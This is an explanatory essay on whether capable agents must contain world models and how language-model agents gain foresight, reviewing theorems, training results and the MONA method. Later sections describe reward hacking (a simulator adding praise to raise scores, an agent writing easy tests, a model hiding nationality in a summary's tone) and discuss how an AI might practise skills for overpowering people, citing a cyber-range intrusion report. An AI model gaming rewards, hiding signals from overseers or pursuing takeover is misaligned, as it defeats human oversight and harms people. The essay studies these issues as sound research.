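The bound does not cover goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no better method could fill this gap for purely myopic agents, which care only about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely. If all its actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whether the chance of reaching that state is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the chance from its choices.

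A chess network isn't myopic in this sense, because its training favours moves that lead to a win much later. It falls outside the theorem because it has only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much a policy with one goal reveals. They considered an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment, and then learns which action the best policy takes in each state. For almost any reward, the observer gains

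information in bits = (number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

In an environment with 47 states and four actions, about the size of the maze that Dyna-Q learned, a policy that picks one action for each state can be specified in 47 × 2 = 94 bits. A full model of the environment consists of 47 × 4 × 46 = 8,648 separate probabilities, so 94 bits can convey only a small part of it.

The formula follows from a symmetry. There are 4⁴⁷ possible policies, and each is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments, because relabelling the actions turns one policy into another. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one share out of 4⁴⁷. This amounts to two bits per state, exactly enough to name one of four actions. The policy does carry information about the world, but only as a list of the best action in each state, without the payoffs.

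A chess network could be a list of this kind, compressed into weights that also work for new positions. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so all of the network's foresight may have taken place during training. The theorem also doesn't show that the network lacks a model, and researchers have found direct evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's networks.

Agents trained on a few goals also provide some evidence. In a project listed by MATS, an AI safety research programme, researchers found that agents trained on only a handful of reward functions encoded accurate models of several simple environments. In one of these, Reacher, a simulated arm moves to a target. The agent had trained only on goals about the arm's position. The researchers extracted its implicit model and, using only that model, trained new policies for goals about velocity. These policies were close to optimal, so the original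 agent's policy contained enough information for goals it had never trained on.

### Random policies and hidden states

Many real policies choose partly at random, and most agents can't see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both situations. With a random policy, the observer looks for the point at which the red flag becomes more likely than the blue one, which works only if δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could meet the requirement by tossing a coin to choose every flag, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices.

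With N tries, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, this comes to about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a policy that never chooses at random. An agent that sometimes chooses at random therefore needs somewhat less knowledge of its environment, but it still needs some.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required tries. It only needs judgment at the start, when it decides which result is more likely. The goals in the original proof therefore test an agent's ability to judge likelihoods more than its ability to act cleverly.

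The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent could achieve one without knowing that it had. If they referred instead to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing in every state could do perfectly well without a model. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

This makes the theorem less impressive as a claim about action. Choosing between "at most three landings" and "more than three" is close to answering a question about probability, so it's unsurprising that good choices reveal the probability. Harwood and colleagues also find this class of goals unnatural. An agent might be excellent at ordinary errands and very bad at goals that involve counting landings.

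Cifuentes partly answers this worry by showing that much simpler goals are enough. The robot could choose between landing one jump and missing several in a row. If its chance of landing is 30%, it should prefer three misses (34% likely) to one landing, but one landing to four misses (24% likely). From these two choices, an observer can tell that the chance of landing is between about 28% and 32%. These are still bets on how often something happens, but they are closer to the choices an ordinary task might require.

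Another approach to hidden states recovers a model of what the agent will observe, not of the states themselves. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, ICML 2026) assumes that the environment regularly starts again, as chess does with each new game. An observer can then recreate a history and query the agent about it many times. Each recreated history only has to support nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state. Accepting these near matches adds a small, limited error but greatly reduces the number of samples needed. The theorem still requires an agent that is optimal for a rich class of goals, so resets alone don't make it apply to a chess network.

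The original theorem also requires the agent to do well at every goal in its range. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance, and allows both random policies and hidden states. Nayebi proves that simple either-or bets are not enough to recover an agent's predictions when states are hidden. For example, one forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% and another who puts it at 90% will both bet on rain. But if they can choose between that bet and a lottery with a 70% chance of winning the same prize, the first will take the lottery and the second will still bet on rain. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover an agent's predictions from enough choices of this kind.

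How much of a model an agent must have depends on its goals. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Where the goals do test a distinction, the agent has to remember it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies environments that look the same at some point but call for incompatible actions. Nayebi proves that an agent whose memory is the same in two situations that call for opposite bets must do badly in at least one of them.

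A model can therefore be partial and still support a wide range of tasks. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents that can follow a general range of language instructions must have predictive models of the states and actions relevant to those instructions. In tests on tabletop robot tasks, searching with partial models involved fewer options at each step and led to higher rewards than searching with full world models.

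### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" fits the proof better than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model when it acts.

A lookup table can contain a model without using it. The team's test environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten tries for each, the proof needs about 20,000 goals. A program could store the right first action for each of these goals, along with directions from each state to every other. An observer could recover the environment's probabilities from the program's choices, even though the program only looks up entries. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist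 Agents* that people use the term "world model" so loosely that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

However, a table couldn't handle every possible goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so even a small environment soon has too many to store. An agent that did well at nearly all of them would have to work out its answers from something more compact. A model that it consults is a natural candidate, but the theorem doesn't establish this argument about storage.

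The theorem is a mixed result for the sceptic. It supports the idea that broad competence and prediction go together, and Richens and colleagues take it as a reason to build systems with explicit world models, as LeCun recommends. But it also means that the sceptic can't dismiss a system that does well at many multi-step goals just because its developers trained it only to choose actions or words. The sceptic would have to show by testing that the system isn't that competent. Language-model agents are the obvious systems to test, because people can give them almost any goal.

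The objection about training is also much weaker for such agents. The finished policy contains their knowledge of what leads to what, regardless of where it came from, and this includes how to pursue goals that nobody had in mind during training.

Still, a dangerous system wouldn't have to be general in this sense. A program built only to make money for its owner would have one fixed goal, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that it contained a model, however much harm it did.

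The theorem is more relevant if the system can't try again after failing. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent would need to learn a world model if it had to achieve the goals in their proof without repeated attempts, perhaps because a failure could kill it. An AI system that people would switch off after one failed attempt to defeat them would be in a similar position.

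## Where language-model agents get foresight

The theorem about agents with many goals holds regardless of where their knowledge came from, so it doesn't explain how a language model could learn to predict anything. Language-model agents carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the replies, and nothing like Stockfish has scored those commands in advance. These agents learn about consequences from text that people wrote, rewards for finishing tasks, and training on the results of real or simulated actions.

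### Plans in human text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Much of this text describes what people did and what happened next. Zhu points out that predicting such records can teach a model both how to act and what actions lead to. Let g be someone's goal, h the events so far, a the next action and o what follows it:

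P(a, o | h, g) = P(a | h, g) × P(o | h, a, g)

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is an environment model. Suppose a mechanic's log reads: "Engine would not start. Replaced the battery. Started at once." To predict the second sentence, a model has to infer what a mechanic would do, and to predict the third, it has to infer what a new battery would do.

Unlike the chess labels, text can also include reasons. People who write plans often explain why they rejected an option, and a model can apply that explanation elsewhere. Training on text has therefore given language models a great deal of other people's foresight about almost everything people plan.

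However, writers seldom know what would have happened if they had acted differently. Zhu also warns that ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods. Knowledge from text doesn't always make a model good at acting, either. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 8 billion parameters before training it on their tasks. It completed 25% of the household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based game, but none of the purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. That model is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

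### Rewards for finished tasks

Reinforcement learning can improve an agent without showing it a good attempt. The agent tries a task, a program checks whether it succeeded, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses a common version called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt receives a score:

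A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The group's average replaces a critic, so the method needs no forecast of how well the agent will do. But if all eight attempts fail, each scores zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

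The same study compared rewarding an agent for success with rewarding it for prediction. In the prediction training, the agent reasoned about an action it had taken and predicted the environment's response. It earned 1 if its prediction was close enough in meaning to the real response and 0 otherwise, with no reward for completing tasks. The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and for τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests.

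| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the starting model | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Rewards for success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Rewards for prediction | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewards for prediction, then for success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

In the household game, rewards for success made by far the larger difference. With them, a small model scored well above GPT-5, which scored 49.3% without this training. In customer service, the two kinds of reward helped about equally, and GPT-5 remained ahead at 59.3%. An agent can therefore become very competent at some tasks without being trained to predict the consequences of its actions. Prediction is still part of its history, though, because the starting models had already learned by predicting human text.

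Training on predictions can also backfire. When the team trained the household agent to reproduce the exact wording of each reply, without reasoning first, its success rate fell to 2.8%. Rewarding closeness in meaning worked better, but *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, points out that a prediction close to the truth may still lead to a different decision. For example, "The refund went through" and "The refund is awaiting approval" are similar sentences but call for different next steps.

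### Learning from the results of actions

An agent that only imitates experts never sees what would have happened if it had done something else. Zhang and colleagues designed a method to fill this gap without rewards:

1. Take a situation from an expert's demonstration.
2. Have the agent propose several actions other than the expert's.
3. Carry out each action in the environment and record the result.
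4. Train the agent on these results as well as on the expert's choice.

The last step has two versions. In the first, the agent learns to predict the result of each action before it learns to imitate the expert. This is close to learning a world model in LeCun's sense. In the second, the agent compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. For example, it might explain that a $30 shirt breaks the customer's $20 limit. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

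The table gives success rates for the model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Imitation only | With prediction | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments in text) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
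| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The explanations helped because the agent had seen the results of its actions. When the team had the model explain the expert's choices without trying any alternatives, training on those explanations lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0% and its ALFWorld score from 80.5% to 74.2%. The researchers suspect that these explanations contained invented facts. A model can evidently write reasons that sound like foresight without knowing what its actions would do.

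Code is especially convenient for this kind of training because running a program shows exactly what it does. *CWM* (2025), from a team at Meta, describes a model trained on records of more than 120 million Python functions, which list the values of each function's variables line by line as it runs. The team added 3 million records of agents working on software, and later used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The finished model scored 94.3% on a test of predicting what short programs return. Running code, like applying the rules of chess, shows what each step leads to but not which step is best.

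### Simulators made of text

Real websites are hard for agents to practise on because they are slow, they usually can't return to an earlier state, and some actions, such as deleting an item, are irreversible. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model on recorded interactions with real environments so that it could simulate them. When an agent issues a command, the simulator reasons about what the command would do, then writes the next state and decides whether the agent has earned a reward.

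The table gives success rates for an agent with 8 billion parameters trained by GRPO.

| Where the agent practised | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real environment, 80,000 steps | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Simulator only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Simulator, then 5,000 real steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Practice in the simulator worked nearly as well as real practice in the first two environments. On the realistic websites it worked better than real practice, though the agent still failed about nine tasks in ten. Skills carried over between shopping and other websites, but much less from websites to household chores.

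These agents learn from imagined experience, as Dreamer does, so the objection that training supplied the foresight applies well to them. It applies even better to the method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), in which a language model uses records of past AI experiments to predict the results of proposed ones. Its predictions serve much the same purpose as Stockfish's labels, because they help train agents that do AI research.

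*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a simulator for seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines and Android phones. The team collected more than 10 million records of interactions and trained the simulator in three stages. It first learned to predict the environment's replies, then learned to reason before predicting. The third stage used reinforcement learning to improve the predictions, with another model scoring most of them and programs checking others. During this stage, the simulator began adding praise to its predictions, such as remarks that an operation had gone perfectly, because this raised its scores. The team changed the scoring to discourage this.

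To train search agents, the team had the simulator generate fictional worlds, including one set in 2030 in which 430 people had moved to Mars. The agents had to search for facts that existed only in those worlds, so they couldn't answer from memory. They then took a test in filling in tables with information from the real web. One agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 out of 100, while an agent that had practised with a live search engine reached 45.6.

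The simulator achieved this because it was instructed to give incomplete answers in the search results, not because it was more realistic. The agent had to open pages to find the rest, and it went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4, while the agent with the live search engine came to open only 1.5. Practice in a made-up world can therefore teach a useful skill. But when the simulator lacked careful instructions, practice in it slightly lowered another agent's score on a test of using software tools, from 32.4% to 31.5%.

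Simulators also have difficulty keeping track of earlier actions. If an agent deletes a file, the file should still be gone many steps later. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) addresses this with a simulator that keeps a record of the current state and uses notes on how the real environment behaves. When the researchers repeated agents' commands in the real environment, commands from this simulator were more likely to work than commands from simpler ones.

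### Predictions written before acting

Unlike BT4, many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. An agent can write that a command would fail, consider another and then choose between them. An agent that does this is predicting consequences while deciding, so it is not search-free in the way a chess network is. Its reasoning may still be much less systematic than Stockfish's search.

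The Qwen Team measured how accurate such predictions are in an agent's attempts at command-line tasks. When the agent's reasoning explicitly predicted what would happen next, the prediction was right 69.9% of the time. This rose to 78.3% after the team trained the agent to predict environments' replies. The figures leave out turns without an explicit prediction, so they don't show how often the agent looked ahead.

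In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages to the list's address. Before the prediction training, the agent expected that a routing rule would be enough, and it tried one after another until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check whether the recipient existed before checking the route. The agent added the address to the known recipients, and the messages went through.

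The training also raised the agent's success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 33.3% to 39.6%, although it had practised only single predictions and issued no commands. The team concludes that the agent acts better because it predicts better. This is plausible, and the mail server is a good example. But training that improved the agent's general reasoning could have raised both its prediction accuracy and its success rate, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

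The team also tested how well leading models available in mid-2026 could simulate an environment. A judge model compared each predicted reply with the real one and scored it for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.6, slightly below the 58.7 of the team's own largest simulator. These scores measure quality, not the percentage of predictions that were correct. The best score in software engineering was 68.5, but the best in web search was only 37.8, because the model has to predict what constantly changing websites contain. *WMLLM* (2026), which makes agents predict the outcome of a proposed solution before trying it, adds that language models tend to predict well over short periods and less reliably over long ones.

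Agents don't always make good use of predictions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a simulator they could consult before acting. In the tasks that involved taking actions, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Some agents still used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of its predictions. Having the simulator sometimes lowered performance, by up to 5%. In the tasks that involved taking actions, most models did worse on average with it, but the GPT-5 models did not.

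Those agents had to decide when to consult an outside tool, which is different from predicting in their own reasoning. But written reasoning can also have little influence on a model's actions, as in the study where deleting the deeper parts of models' reasoning hardly changed their moves. A prediction in the text is therefore good evidence that a model can foresee a result, but weaker evidence that the model acted on that prediction.

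Given these results, LeCun's April 2026 claim that almost no agents can predict the outcomes of their actions seems too strong. The claim reported in October, that language models don't predict consequences reliably, is easier to defend. An agent that gets one in five explicit predictions wrong is unreliable by most standards, but it can still get a lot done because it sees the result of each command and can adjust.

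### Moves that nobody can rehearse

The sceptic's best remaining point is that these methods can't teach foresight in politics, business or war. Stockfish can score any chess position, and a program can check whether an agent bought the right shirt, but nothing comparable can score moves in those fields. No simulator reproduces a whole society, and nobody can restart a real one to try something else. Barak and Edelman call the difficulty of predicting the future one of the points of their essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*.

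Learning to cause an unprecedented catastrophe is even harder. Human text contains no account of how anyone succeeded, and reinforcement learning can't help if every attempt fails, because GRPO then gives every attempt a score of zero. A machine trying to overpower people would have few chances to try again, so it would have to rely on long-range predictions about an unfamiliar situation. Zhu warns that training on text guarantees the least for predictions of this kind.

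The usual reply is that an agent that can't practise a takeover can still practise the component skills separately, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people, earning money and writing software. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help, though their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. People also do unprecedented things by combining skills they have practised. The first crew to land on the Moon, in 1969, had rehearsed most of the mission in simulators.

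There is some evidence that skills learned in one setting help in others. When the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to improve predictions about command lines alone, predictions about three other kinds of environment improved too. The agents that practised in invented worlds became better at searching the real web. But skills learned on websites were much less useful for household chores. None of these studies tested anything like a long conflict with people who adapt.

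Combining skills also adds a difficulty that doesn't appear when an agent practises them separately. Suppose a plan depends on ten predictions, each with a 78% chance of being right, and a single error ruins it. If the errors are independent, the plan works only about 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). An agent that can notice a mistake and try again will do far better, because it doesn't need to get all ten predictions right in advance. The no-rehearsal objection is therefore strongest for plans in which an early mistake is both obvious to others and impossible to undo, and much weaker for harm that an agent can attempt quietly and repeatedly, such as fraud or hacking.

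The objection is also narrower than the sceptic's original claim. The sceptic now accepts that agents can get foresight from text, practice and their own reasoning, but holds that this foresight is too poor for one kind of task. That may be true of current agents, but it could change as their predictions improve.

### Leaving the foresight to the overseer

If an agent can get its foresight from several places, developers may be able to choose which one training relies on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method in which long-term foresight comes from an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that does best on

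reward now + expected later rewards

MONA instead favours the action that does best on

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The agent can still learn to take steps towards a distant goal, but only steps the overseer thinks are good. It gains nothing from a plan that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

In an experiment on this, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote computer programs in two steps. It first wrote tests for the program, and a second model rewarded it if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. It could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were too easy.

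In an invented example, thorough and easy tests both earn a reward of 0.9 in the first step, because the reward doesn't depend on how much the tests cover. The program would then pass 60% of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total that ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
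| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards writing easy tests because they lead to a higher reward later, and MONA removes that incentive. In the experiment, the agent learned to write easy tests under ordinary training and earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. It earned lower rewards with MONA but wrote better programs. Both versions were rewarded by the same rules at each step, so the difference came from whether training credited the first step with the results of the second.

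The method works only if the approval is a judgment made in advance. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality predicted the right answer. The team tried basing the approval on results instead of the overseer's foresight, by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The cheating returned, as the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary and the copy responded to the signal.

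An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible for a MONA agent to learn. They expect MONA agents to earn less reward than ordinary ones almost by definition, and they don't recommend the method for current systems, whose cheating is easier to catch by monitoring.

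MONA also leaves the agent's ability to predict intact. The agent may already have learned from human text how to plan far ahead, and it could still do so for reasons that this training didn't create. MONA removes the reward for long-term plans that only the agent understands. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answer to each test.
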